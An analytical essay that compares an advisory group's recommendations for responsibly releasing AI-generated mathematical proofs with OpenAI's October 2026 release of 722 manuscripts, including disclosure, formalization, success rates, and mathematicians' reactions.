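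The people who had just asked companies to stop this work also wanted them to publish quickly, because once a company has solved a problem, withholding the solution does separate harm. After OpenAI said, without giving details, that it had resolved more than 100 problems, a doctoral student two years into a thesis could not know whether the thesis problem was one of them, and could waste more work each week that the details were withheld.

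Releasing results quickly can conflict with releasing them responsibly, however. Searching the literature, rewriting a proof and formalizing it all take time, and AGMAI asks for all three. It does not say how much delay a better paper justifies. A company can therefore cite the call for speed to justify publishing immediately, or say that it is still checking the citations when it wants to wait for a product launch.

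The second principle depends on the view that mathematics should provide understanding as well as correct theorems. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, had argued for this view two weeks earlier in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), writing that academic mathematics "is about understanding, not just about getting answers". He argues that people cannot simply ask mathematicians for answers and do without the reasons, because people who are missing some crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to ask. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut leaves for later. If Cohn is right, an unexplained proof leaves extra work of this kind, and AGMAI's second principle assigns that work to the company that took the shortcut.

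The third principle is that the company should pay for people to study its proofs, but should not choose the people or tell them what to study.

### Papers that somebody understands

The first of AGMAI's two routes, labelled 2.A, is for a paper with a responsible mathematician who fully understands the content. That person should present the work in the usual way, through a preprint, a journal and talks. A company's own employees can use this route. This is reasonable because a mathematician at OpenAI who has worked through a proof line by line can answer questions about it as well as a professor can.

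The talks may be the most useful part for journals and audiences. AGMAI does not say how to establish that the mathematician "fully understands" the work. A signature on a manuscript is very little evidence of that, but a seminar is close to an examination, because it is hard to fake an understanding of a proof for an hour in front of people who know the field.

The division into two routes creates a gap. AGMAI's requests for prompts, costs and failed attempts apply only to the second route, for papers that nobody understands. A company could move a paper to the first route by having an employee study the proof before release, and the traditional norms there do not call for these disclosures. The Leiden Declaration would partly fill the gap, because it would have every paper disclose the tools and computing resources behind it. But it does not cover how many other problems the tool failed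 to solve. Readers might still want to know, because a person's understanding of the proof does not show how selectively the company chose it.

### Citations and readable proofs

The heading of the second route, 2.B, refers to papers that nobody yet understands, but in the text the members apply the route to results that "the people who prompted the AI systems" do not understand. The two categories differ slightly, because an outside specialist may understand a proof that the employee who asked for it does not. The route has two steps, and the first consists of five technical norms for the initial release.

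AGMAI first asks laboratories to do two jobs that would otherwise fall to mathematicians. One is to search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model discovered the ideas independently. Under this norm, the August sphere-packing manuscript should have credited Stephen Miller's earlier paper for any arguments that also appeared there, whether the model had copied or reinvented them.

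But the members also recognize that current models may not be able to match the attribution expected of human mathematicians. They say that a laboratory must still do the best it can with its models. So when a citation is missing, the company can reply that it searched as well as its models allowed, and outsiders cannot watch the search. They can, however, give the published manuscript to a publicly available model and ask it for earlier sources. If that model finds a paper that the company failed to cite, the company could have found it too. The test cannot prove that a company searched well, because the public model may miss the same papers, but it costs very little and can expose a company that barely searched.

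The laboratory should also make the proof readable by prompting its model, or a different one, to write it up as a traditional paper with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI does not want papers "full of wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". Henry Yuen had made much the same complaint about the quantum games paper in August. A specialist can judge this part of the norm by reading the paper, without any information from the company.

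A model that rewrites a result to improve the prose may also hide a difficulty or change a condition without anyone noticing. This may be one reason AGMAI also encourages laboratories to publish the original output, so that readers can compare the two versions when a step in the polished one looks suspicious.

A week before the recommendations came out, Wood told The Harvard Crimson that AI output "often includes plagiarism" and fails to present ideas clearly. She added that it does not document the whole scientific process and that usually no human is willing to take responsibility for it.

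### A repository that no laboratory controls

The second norm is that laboratories should deposit announced results "in a timely manner" in scholarly repositories that no AI laboratory controls. Each submission should have a persistent identifier (a permanent reference that other papers can cite), and the repository should record later changes. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment.

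Hairer had complained about high-profile results appearing on "privately controlled websites". One problem with such sites is that their owners can edit them. A correction like the one OpenAI made in August, to its claim of a decade without progress, is welcome, but later readers need to see both versions to know what the company originally claimed and who corrected it. An independent repository with a version history shows this even if nobody saved a copy.

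arXiv's rules on human authorship and its monthly limit would rule out a release of 100 results that nobody at the company understands. It would otherwise be the obvious repository, because it keeps every version of a paper and gives each one an identifier. The norm does not name another repository.

A week before the recommendations, Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples announced a site that he had developed with friends and colleagues over the previous month. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) argued that existing publication channels were not designed for what might be coming, and proposed a space where mathematicians could openly discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results. He also asked who had contributed what when one person chooses a problem and guides the prompts but an AI system writes the argument. A site run by mathematicians would satisfy AGMAI's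 condition about control, but to satisfy the rest of the norm it would also need permanent identifiers, a record of changes, and someone to keep it running for decades.

In the same norm, AGMAI strongly recommends that laboratories stop using mathematical results as "marketing vehicles to promote their models". It says this practice does great harm to mathematicians. The recommendation is hard to apply because even a factual, modestly worded announcement of a major theorem advertises the model. Readers can object to an exaggerated headline, but they can't identify the point at which an announcement becomes marketing.

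### Prompts, time and cost

The third norm is to disclose the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer), the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation. Woit had proposed something similar on 9 September. He thought mathematicians should expect a detailed explanation of how AI agents were used, as in experimental science, where researchers have to describe the set-up that produced a result.

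Several readers objected. One, who signed as Andrew, pointed out that a computer-checked proof is already easier to verify than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable, even if an idea came to them while putting the bins out. Another, Michael Bussmann, asked why people should demand more of a language model than of their colleagues. He also noted that most scientists could not repeat an enormous experiment, such as one at a particle collider, even with its details published.

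Woit replied that other mathematicians needed to know the methods so that they could use and improve them, not for the sake of reproducibility. The records would also help settle priority disputes. Editors might treat a result differently if somebody had obtained it by typing "solve problem X".

Andrew's argument works if the company is claiming only the theorem. Usually it also claims that its model found the proof with little or no help, and a Lean file is no evidence for that. A commenter called Deane suspected that OpenAI kept its prompts private because it did not want to admit that people had guided the model. That was speculation, but publishing the prompts would be the natural way to answer it.

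The published figures would still need some explanation. Estimates of the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof had differed by a factor of more than ten, depending on the assumed price of computation, and a company could report any of them as "the estimated cost". It would also have to say whether the figure included failed attempts. With the token count and the price per token, readers can recalculate the cost, although they still have to trust the company's count. A summary of the chain of thought has a similar weakness, because its writer decides which dead ends and human interventions to leave out.

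### Formalization that others can use

AGMAI asks laboratories to formalize their proofs "as far as possible". It also asks for several things that make the files easier to check, such as a "challenge file for comparator". This file contains only the statements to be proved and the definitions they need. Comparator is a tool that checks whether a separate Lean proof establishes exactly those statements and uses no assumptions beyond a permitted list.

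TS, one of Woit's commenters, feared that the million lines of Lean in the Navier–Stokes proof might contain an axiom that simply assumed the conclusion. Comparator would reject a proof that relied on such an axiom. It would also save a human reader from searching the million lines for the theorem, because the challenge file contains the theorem's statement. The reader still has to check that the statement and its definitions mean what they are supposed to mean.

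The other items are more clerical: copyright headers, so that people know whether they may reuse the code, and a file called formalization.yaml, which holds information about the project in a standard format. AGMAI also suggests machine-readable data linking the ordinary paper to the formal proof, so that a reader puzzled by a lemma can find the corresponding Lean code. If a company publishes a correct formal proof alongside a written proof with a mistake in it, the links make it easier for a reader who finds the mistake to see how the formal version avoids it.

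If formalization would cause "unacceptable delays", a laboratory may publish first, provided it clearly states how much it has formalized. For example, it might have formalized the new argument but assumed some well-known theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean. Specialists usually accept this, but they need a list of those theorems, because an undetected mistake is most likely to occur where the new argument applies an old theorem outside its proper conditions.

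### How the company chose its problems

Under the fifth norm, a laboratory should document "how exactly AI came to be used on that particular problem" every time it releases a solution. If it releases many results at once, it should also publish a document that refers to all of them, explains how it chose the problems and reports how many other problems of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

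The first part would have been useful during the Navier–Stokes dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "rumors on the internet" had prompted the company to start on 1 September. Woit looked for these rumours and found one that first appeared on 4 September, but none from 1 September. Another account, posted on 5 September, described them as third-hand private communications that had started at OpenAI. None of this proves that anyone passed on Tristan Buckmaster's ideas. But when a company explains its choice of problem only loosely, people try to reconstruct the story from social media posts. A dated account of who heard what, and when the company started work, would have given them firmer evidence to check.

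The second part would let readers work out the kind of success rate missing from OpenAI's August release, but two companies could follow it honestly and report very different numbers. One might count a problem as "tried" if a single agent had spent ten minutes on it, while the other might count only problems that had received thousands of agent-hours. They would also have to decide which unsolved problems were as hard as the solved ones, and they may be tempted to judge a problem harder after their model has failed on it. Readers could make these choices themselves if companies published the full list of attempts and the computation used on each, but AGMAI asks only for the number.

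A simpler way around the norm is to publish results one at a time, because AGMAI asks for the count of failures only when many results come out together. A company that published one theorem a week for two years would have to explain how it came to each problem, but it would not have to mention the problems it had abandoned.

### Paying for understanding

Step II covers what happens after release. A laboratory that has published proofs nobody understands should pay for the work of understanding them. AGMAI links the level of support to the importance and complexity of the results. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) says the money might go to grants or conferences. It could also pay mathematicians to repair citations and exposition where a model's best effort was not good enough.

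AGMAI wants existing, separate nonprofit institutions with procedures for distributing money to decide which projects to fund, rather than the laboratories or AGMAI itself. This keeps the advisers away from the funds. Hairer and his colleagues could hardly claim to be independent if their advice gave them control of an AI company's grants. Using existing institutions also makes it harder for a company to set up a friendly foundation of its own.

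Under Step II, mathematicians would do the checking and write-ups, and the company would pay for this work. This responds to Tasmin, who had urged mathematicians to withhold such work because companies were benefiting from it. Large enough payments might also discourage a company from releasing 100 unexplained proofs, because each one would add to the cost.

Importance and complexity are reasonable grounds for paying more, but they do not determine an amount. One person could conclude that a major theorem calls for a week-long workshop, and another that it calls for five years of salaries. Outsiders can easily confirm that a company has donated, but whether it has given enough is a matter of opinion unless people agree on a figure beforehand.

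The money could also undermine the third principle. Even if a nonprofit chooses every recipient, a fund for studying one company's proofs draws people towards the problems the company chose. A young mathematician with no permanent job may find it easier to get paid for explaining a machine's theorem than for pursuing an original question. The nonprofit could reduce this pressure by also funding the surrounding field, though the company might then question paying for unrelated mathematics. I don't expect any rule to remove the tension completely, because AGMAI wants the money to follow the results and the research to remain free.

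### Access to the models

The document's third section concerns access to powerful models. AGMAI introduces it as "some comments", so it has a weaker status than the numbered norms. Alonso summarizes it as a call for equitable access, so that science does not divide into a hierarchy of those who have the technology and those who do not. Matteo Capucci, a mathematician who liked the recommendations, drew a stronger conclusion. In a post the next morning, he took the group to be telling laboratories that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models (Capucci, 2026).

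Access would remove the reason for the group's opening objection, which was to models that the scientific community cannot use. It would also allow tests that disclosure alone does not. If a company publishes its prompts but not the model, readers can study the prompts but cannot run them. With access, they could test whether the same prompts lead to a similar proof, or whether the model fails on related problems that the company never mentioned. Their results might differ from the company's because these systems vary from run to run and the company may have changed the model since, but repeated failure would be informative.

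Wider access would not reduce the number of proofs that nobody understands, and could easily increase it. Permission to use a model also would not put everyone on an equal footing, because a mathematician with an ordinary account and no budget could not run agents on the scale that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes.

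## OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, set against the recommendations

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on the file-hosting site GitHub. They came from the internal model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the results form 372 families of related manuscripts. In the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, family 102 includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that it is hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. The family also includes separate papers on related problems, such as Max-Cut and Vertex Cover.

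The results cover 17 disciplines, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). Theoretical computer science has the most families, with 40, followed by combinatorics with 37 and algebraic and complex geometry with 36. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which usually take more than finding one object with the right properties.

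The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at the edge. The model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, there are none to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Another manuscript answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by arguing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

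OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Constantin mentions two results that did not follow the standard procedure: the zeta function result, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects.

### "Drawn on"

OpenAI mentioned the advice in one sentence of a short announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It wrote that it had been consulting AGMAI and had "drawn on their advice and public recommendations" in deciding how to release the results. It did not say that it had adopted the recommendations, nor did it list the ones it had followed.

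TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI "said it followed" the group's recommendations, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own phrase, "drawn on". The same article pointed out that the company had not accepted all the recommendations. OpenAI can't be blamed for a reporter's paraphrase, but a company that says it has "drawn on" recommendations can expect some people to think it followed them.

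OpenAI's sentence also covers advice that AGMAI gave in private. If AGMAI's members had said, for example, that ten reasoning summaries would be enough for a first release, OpenAI could have followed their advice and still fallen short of the published recommendations. Outsiders can compare the release only with those recommendations.

OpenAI was fairly candid about two shortcomings in its announcement. It wrote that it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives" that would meet the group's guidelines, which implies that its own repository did not. It also committed to improving citations and exposition in future releases. Less than three weeks later, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians, students and enthusiasts to help improve the write-ups, which they said could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations.

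The announcement contains only two figures about the release: the number of summaries (ten) and the average computation time per result (about three hours). The totals for manuscripts, families and attempted problems come from people who described OpenAI's repository.

### The recommendations one by one

In the last column below, "public files" means anyone with the right expertise can check the item using what OpenAI has published. "Company records" means the answer depends on logs or messages that only OpenAI holds. "Too vague" means AGMAI's wording gives no threshold to check against.

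| AGMAI asked laboratories to | OpenAI's announcement | In the repository | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued evaluation of internal models is important | 372 result families from an unreleased model | Public files: OpenAI says it is continuing |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | Better citations in future releases | Some incomplete citations, according to Nellore and colleagues | Public files, for a specialist |
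| Write each proof as a readable, conventional paper | Better exposition in future releases | Papers with abstracts; some are hard to follow | Public files, for a specialist |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | GitHub for now, with alternatives under consideration | OpenAI's own repository, with a revision log and citation blocks | Public files |
| Name the model | "An internal frontier model" | An unreleased internal model | Public files |
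| Publish the prompts for each result | Not mentioned | Prompts for ten results, according to Leech and colleagues | Public files for the number, company records for completeness |
| Publish a summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries | Ten summaries | Public files for the number, company records for accuracy |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what is formalized | Lean versions of "many" proofs, with more to come | Lean proofs for about 42% | Public files |
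| List all the results in one document | Not mentioned | An overview of the whole collection | Public files |
| Give the time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | The same average | Company records |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on attempted problems | A total of about 4,000 attempted | Company records |
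| Explain how they chose the problems | Not mentioned | A statement that the problems were part of an evaluation | Company records |
| Release results as soon as possible | Not mentioned | Some manuscripts dated 23 September | Too vague |
| Avoid using results to market models | Not mentioned | Not applicable | Too vague |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Workshops, conferences and special programmes | Not applicable | Too vague on the amount; outsiders can check events once they happen |

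### What the public files settle

AGMAI's first request is the easiest to judge because OpenAI publicly turned it down, though without mentioning it. OpenAI wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly, and that this was why it was "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models" on mathematics and other sciences.

OpenAI's reason has some merit. A company needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, and problems with published solutions make a poor test if the model was trained on those solutions. But OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, when 400 chosen at random would have been enough to measure a 9% success rate to within about three percentage points. It may have wanted separate figures for each field, which would take more problems, but it does not give that reason in the announcement.

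If OpenAI had agreed to stop, the row would belong with those that need company records to check, because outsiders cannot see what an internal model is working on. Outsiders can believe a refusal without them, since the company has little reason to invent one.

#### Hosting

OpenAI controls its repository, whereas AGMAI recommended one that no laboratory controls. The repository does meet part of the norm. OpenAI keeps a public log of revisions, which listed repairs and withdrawals within days of the release. Constantin reports that every earlier version will stay public and that each paper has its own citation block.

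A citation block is weaker than the persistent identifier that AGMAI asked for. Other authors can paste the block into a bibliography, but its address works only while OpenAI keeps the files in the same place. With an identifier such as a DOI, an outside registry can send readers to the new location if the files move.

The version history has a similar weakness, because the owner of a GitHub repository can rewrite its history or delete the repository. Anyone who downloaded a copy beforehand can then show what changed, and OpenAI made copying easy by publishing everything under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits altering and redistributing the files. Mathematicians also do not have to wait for OpenAI to choose a host, since Nellore and colleagues had their own repository for revised versions running by 24 October and were looking for reviewers in each field.

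No version history covers what happened before publication. The *OpenAI Math Collection* has 372 families, but their numbers go up to at least 376, so OpenAI must have left some numbers unused. It may have merged or dropped a few families while preparing the release, which would be normal, but readers have no way to find out whether it did.

#### Citations and exposition

OpenAI promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases, but AGMAI had asked for this work on the initial release. Volunteers were doing some of it by late October.

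The dates on the manuscripts may help explain this. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture and its companion papers on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover are dated 23 September, and AGMAI did not publish its recommendations until 29 September. OpenAI then had only a week to bring its whole collection into line with them. It might have known from its conversations with AGMAI what the recommendations would be, and it could have held papers back until a model had rewritten them, but AGMAI had also asked it to publish as soon as possible.

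The abstract on the Unique Games Conjecture meets part of the standard. It states exactly what the paper proves, including the range of each constant, which is the kind of precision AGMAI asked for. A reader would need the whole paper to judge whether its introduction is friendly or its argument intelligible.

Specialists can check both citations and exposition from the public files, but checking all 722 manuscripts would take a lot of work. A typical referee's report takes eight to ten hours, so one report on each manuscript would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours, or roughly three to four years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could do it alone, because the papers span 17 disciplines. The citations in most of the manuscripts may therefore be unchecked, even though outsiders are able to check them.

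#### Prompts and reasoning summaries

AGMAI asked for the prompts and a summarized chain of thought for every result. OpenAI announced summaries for ten results and did not mention prompts. Leech and colleagues found that those ten results, under 3% of the 372 families, came with both prompts and summaries.

The recommendations allow summaries, so OpenAI fell short on their number, not their form. Leech and colleagues object to the repository calling these files "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts, whereas a trace would normally be the record itself.

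OpenAI's reason for publishing so few prompts is less clear. If nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, the full set would be a few hundred texts. Many may use the same template with a different problem inserted, in which case OpenAI could publish the template once with the list of problems. The company might have a good reason to withhold the prompts, for example if they reveal how it runs its models, but it gave none in the announcement.

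The ten published prompts let readers look for help that OpenAI might not have thought to mention. If a prompt suggested a method, the claim that the model found the proof on its own would need qualifying. But readers cannot confirm that each prompt is complete. OpenAI also chose which ten to publish, and readers could have learned more about the other 362 results from ten drawn at random.

#### Lean proofs

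Published accounts disagree on how much of the release has Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge, cites OpenAI as saying that 300 of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, had formalized top-line results. The total is presumably 719 because OpenAI had removed three of the original 722 papers by then. Leech and colleagues also give 42%, but as a share of the 372 problems. Actu Alt Plus reported on 8 October that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, had a formalized main result.

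The figure of 162 is most likely a count of families. It would be 44% of the 372 families, close to the other figures, and OpenAI files its notes on the Lean proofs by family number. If so, Actu Alt Plus divided families by manuscripts and got about half the right share. OpenAI wrote only "many" in its announcement, which doesn't settle the question, but anyone could count the files in the repository.

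Whichever count is right, a large part of the release has no machine-checked proof. OpenAI warns on the repository's front page that some of the results without one "could have issues". This is roughly what AGMAI asked for when it allowed laboratories to publish first and state clearly what they had formalized. OpenAI also promised to add more Lean proofs, which suggests that it had not yet gone "as far as possible" and had chosen not to wait.

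A reader who wants to rely on one paper may also need to know the status of the results it depends on. The 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results in the same release, and Leech and colleagues describe both as unconfirmed. If either were wrong, the proof would fail even if all its own steps were correct. A Lean proof of the main theorem would have the same weakness if it assumed the two results.

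The theorem about the zeta function is a good example of a release that outsiders can check. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove. Somebody outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check. But Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed, across the collection, that the formal statements matched the original problems.

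### What only OpenAI's records could settle

OpenAI gave the average computing used per result as the equivalent of "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". ChatGPT Pro is an expensive subscription to the company's chatbot, so its customers can make sense of this unit, but it doesn't specify a number of tokens or a cost in money. Leech and colleagues had to guess at the conversion, and estimated between 1 and 20 million tokens and between $100 and $1,000 per result. They stressed that these ranges were very rough.

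AGMAI had asked for the time and cost of each result, and an average can hide large differences between results. If 371 of the results had taken one hour each and the last had taken 745, for example, the average would still be three hours. Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale, because Leech and colleagues suspect that the zeta function theorem took far more than three hours. OpenAI may also have left its two exceptional results out of the average. But Leech and colleagues are surely right that the typical result needed far fewer agents than the 10,000 that worked on Navier–Stokes.

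OpenAI has the logs it needs to publish the figure for each result. Outsiders would still have to trust the figures, but they could see which theorems took few resources to prove.

#### Counting the failures

The table shows what 372 successes would mean for three totals of attempted problems. The first and last totals are invented for comparison. The middle one is the approximate figure OpenAI gives in its repository, as Constantin and others report.

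| Problems attempted | Share solved, counting all 372 as successes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustrative) | 37% |
| About 4,000 (OpenAI's figure) | About 9% |
| 10,000 (illustrative) | 3.7% |

The repository would contain the same 722 manuscripts in all three cases. If OpenAI had tried 10,000 problems and reported 4,000, outsiders could not tell from the proofs. There is no sign that it did this, and a company that wanted to exaggerate would probably have reported a rate above 9%. But the only evidence for the number of problems tried is OpenAI's own statement.

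OpenAI disclosed much more than in August, when it released ten solutions with no information about failures. But AGMAI asked more specifically for the number of problems "of comparable difficulty" that the model tried and failed to solve. If each family counts as one solved problem, about 3,600 problems remain, some of which were probably much harder than anything the model solved. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 were comparable and all the successes came from among them, the success rate on comparable problems would be 37%, the same as in the first row. To justify a figure like that, OpenAI would have to publish the list of problems and explain how it had judged their difficulty.

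The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. The 372 results, about 9% of 4,000, include partial ones. If OpenAI fully solved 63% of these problems, that makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of 4,000. Counting only the 42% with complete Lean proofs gives about 156, or 4%. All three rates are accurate if described correctly, but a news story will usually have room for only one.

It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but this describes the run that worked and does not exclude earlier runs on the same problem. A 9% success rate could come from a model that succeeds on about one run in 11, or from a weaker model given several tries. For example, an agent with a 2% chance of success on each run would solve almost 10% of problems if it had five independent tries at each. Mathematicians deciding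 whether to spend their own money on a problem would want to know which of these the rate reflects.

"Three hours per result" is a misleading guide to what someone would pay for a new theorem, because it leaves out the failed attempts. If all 4,000 problems had taken three hours each, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. At the dollar range given by Leech and colleagues, each result would then have cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. These figures are only illustrative, since failed runs may have been shorter or longer than successful ones.

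Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate with a 45% rate that they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. If both figures are right, the most natural explanation is that OpenAI tested the model on a different set of problems the first time. Each figure would then measure the model's performance on one list that OpenAI put together, not its general ability.

A list drawn up by somebody else lets readers partly get around this without OpenAI having to disclose anything. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 problems from a "top 500" of open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. OpenAI may have tried fewer than 500 of them, so the model's success rate on this list is at least 18%, about twice the overall figure, provided that the proofs are correct and the ranking was not drawn up with the release in mind.

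Surprisingly, the model seems to have done better on prominent problems than on the rest. Perhaps the prominent ones are no harder than obscure ones, or OpenAI tried them more often, or the other 3,500 or so included many that people had avoided for good reason. Knowing how the company chose its problems would help to decide between these explanations. OpenAI reportedly described them as part of an evaluation of the model. That explains why it did the work, but AGMAI wanted to know how AI came to be used on each problem. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, readers had reason to care about such details, including whether any problem was on the list because a mathematician had been working on it in ChatGPT. A dated list of problems would help, but only internal records could answer that question.

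### What is too vague to judge

OpenAI released the manuscripts 15 days after saying that its model had resolved more than 100 problems. AGMAI had asked for results "as soon as possible", and reasonable people could disagree about whether 15 days was too long. A doctoral student working on one of those problems lost two weeks. But OpenAI spent some of that time consulting the group and waiting for its recommendations, and a slower release might have had better citations. The dates on the manuscripts don't settle the question, because they don't show when the model first found each proof or what the staff did with it afterwards.

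The recommendation against marketing is also hard to apply, because OpenAI's announcement could be read as either an advertisement or a notice. The announcement is restrained. OpenAI did not call the results historic or mention any particular theorem, and readers had no product to buy because the company had not released the model. But OpenAI published the announcement on its own site, under a title about the progress of AI, and said it was working to release the model.

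OpenAI said it would fund "a series of workshops, conferences, and special programs" about understanding major results produced by AI, with more information to follow. It gave no amount or dates, and AGMAI had not specified an amount either. OpenAI's wording is loose enough that either three workshops or a ten-year research programme would satisfy it.

AGMAI specifically recommended that existing nonprofit institutions choose which projects to fund. OpenAI did not state in its announcement who will choose them. Once the first programme opens, mathematicians will be able to see who selected its topics and participants. If OpenAI selected them itself, it will have gone against the recommendation.

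## How outside experts judged the 6 October release

### AGMAI after the release

AGMAI's nine members were best placed to judge whether OpenAI had followed their advice, because nobody else outside the company knows what they told it in private, but they do not appear to have published a judgment. The closest thing to one came the day after the release, when Constantin reported that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called it "the beginning, not the completion", presumably of the work of understanding the proofs, which they had asked OpenAI to help pay for. Constantin also quotes the group's fairly sharp criticism that laboratories' research with internal models "risks creating a two-tier system". Readers cannot learn from either remark which recommendations OpenAI had met.

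This does not imply approval. Monitoring was never part of the group's job, and a proper assessment would have required reading hundreds of papers and asking OpenAI for its records. The members may also have thought that they would lose their influence over the next release if they criticized this one publicly.

Disapproval is just as hard to infer. Hairer had made clear that members who thought the release disgraceful were free to say so, but the confidentiality rules might stop them from revealing private advice that OpenAI had rejected.

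OpenAI said publicly that it had consulted the group and drawn on its advice. If that had been untrue, the members would have been free to deny it and had a strong reason to do so. Their silence therefore makes it very likely that the consultation took place, though outsiders still cannot tell how much it changed the release.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) judged the release much more harshly on 7 October. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AHM as an independent advocacy group of professional mathematicians who want to protect mathematics from the threat of AI.

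In *Statements* (2026), AHM argued that OpenAI had shown "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". It said that AGMAI had opened its recommendations by asking companies not to test advanced problems on internal models, and that OpenAI ignored this request while claiming to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI. AHM also called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

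AHM is right about what AGMAI asked for, and right that OpenAI did not do it, but its statement does not distinguish testing problems from publishing the results. Much of the testing was over before AGMAI made its request on 29 September. The manuscripts on the Unique Games Conjecture and on multiplication, for example, are dated 23 September. For work already finished, OpenAI could only choose whether to publish. AGMAI wanted significant results released "as soon as possible", so keeping the manuscripts private would have gone against its first principle. AHM's sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" fairly summarises AGMAI's view of the testing, but AGMAI did ask for the results to be released.

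One manuscript fits AHM's complaint better. The paper, on unitary synthesis, a problem about building quantum operations, is dated 5 October, six days after the request. That may only be when it was last revised, and OpenAI has not published the date the model found the proof.

OpenAI's refusal mattered mainly for its future work. It argued that it needed to keep evaluating the model to release it responsibly, and said it wanted to "directly empower scientists" with it. By this account, OpenAI and AGMAI both want mathematicians to use the model themselves, but AGMAI wanted testing to stop until other scientists had access, while OpenAI wanted to test first and give access later. OpenAI's case would have been more persuasive with a release date, because a company can be "working to" release a model for years.

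OpenAI turned down the AGMAI request that would have constrained it most, but "total disregard" is an overstatement because it partly met several others. It published a revision log, a large number of Lean proofs and a count of the problems it had attempted.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), thought AHM's whole position untenable. He imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving pages of unexpected identities from Ramanujan and asking who had told him to prove them. Aaronson argued that open problems are there for anyone to solve, "even a hated corporation". In his view, the statement contained no argument that holding back would serve the public rather than the careers of some mathematicians. He added that nobody could enforce such restraint once ordinary subscribers had models this capable.

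This is a good answer to the idea that companies should leave open problems alone, but it does not address AHM's complaint about AGMAI. A company can be entitled to prove whatever it likes and still owe the public a clear statement that it refused its advisers' first request. Aaronson himself wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to keep pressing AI companies to behave better.

Henry Wilton supplied part of the argument that Aaronson found missing. Writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses on a mathematics blog, he described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries. The problems give the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. In the same collection, Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.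 The public has some stake in this if it wants people to be able to understand what the models prove.

It is hard to know how many mathematicians agree with AHM. Aaronson pointed out that its members speak only for themselves, and he too speaks only for himself. Two weeks later, the 32 participants in the summit at Harvard CMSA recommended "sustained partnerships" between universities, industry and government, guided by mathematicians, which is nearly the opposite of what AHM called for. But some of the 32 came from industry and, like AHM's members, they had not been elected to speak for other mathematicians.

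### Borrowed authority

AHM wrote that OpenAI "claimed to derive its legitimacy" from AGMAI, but OpenAI made no such claim in its announcement. There is some evidence, however, that naming distinguished advisers gives a company legitimacy even when it claims none.

OpenAI featured AGMAI prominently in its publicity. *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the company's X post about the release, which had 15.2 million views and names the group and the Institute for Advanced Study in its second sentence. In a one-line summary of its September announcement, OpenAI had described the group's role as "to guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". A hurried reader could easily think this meant that nine eminent mathematicians and physicists were checking the proofs, which they had never agreed to do.

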